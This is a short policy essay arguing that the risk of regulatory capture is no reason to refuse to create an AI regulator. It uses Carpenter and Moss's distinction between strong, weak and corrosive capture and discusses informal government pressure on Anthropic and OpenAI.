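Congress should not refuse to create a regulator just because companies may capture it. Almost any rule benefits some company, so that reasoning would have ruled out meat inspection and the limits on CFCs. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where companies have made the regulation worse but the public still gains from it. American meat inspection after 1906 looks like weak capture, and the remedy was better inspection.

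Strong capture does happen, as it did at the Civil Aeronautics Board, and Congress was right to abolish that agency. But Congress removed only the control of routes and fares and left the FAA to regulate safety. Legislators who fear an AI cartel can make the same distinction by refusing companies any power over prices or entry while requiring them to test their models.

Companies can also use their influence to weaken or prevent rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Anthropic's draft bill gives more reason to suspect corrosive capture than the kind Sacks described. A legislator who opposes all regulation for fear of capture may therefore give some companies what they want.

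The government can act even without a law. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its models in June, and how the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. A company that wants favours has a better chance of getting them in talks like these than from an agency that has to publish its reasons.
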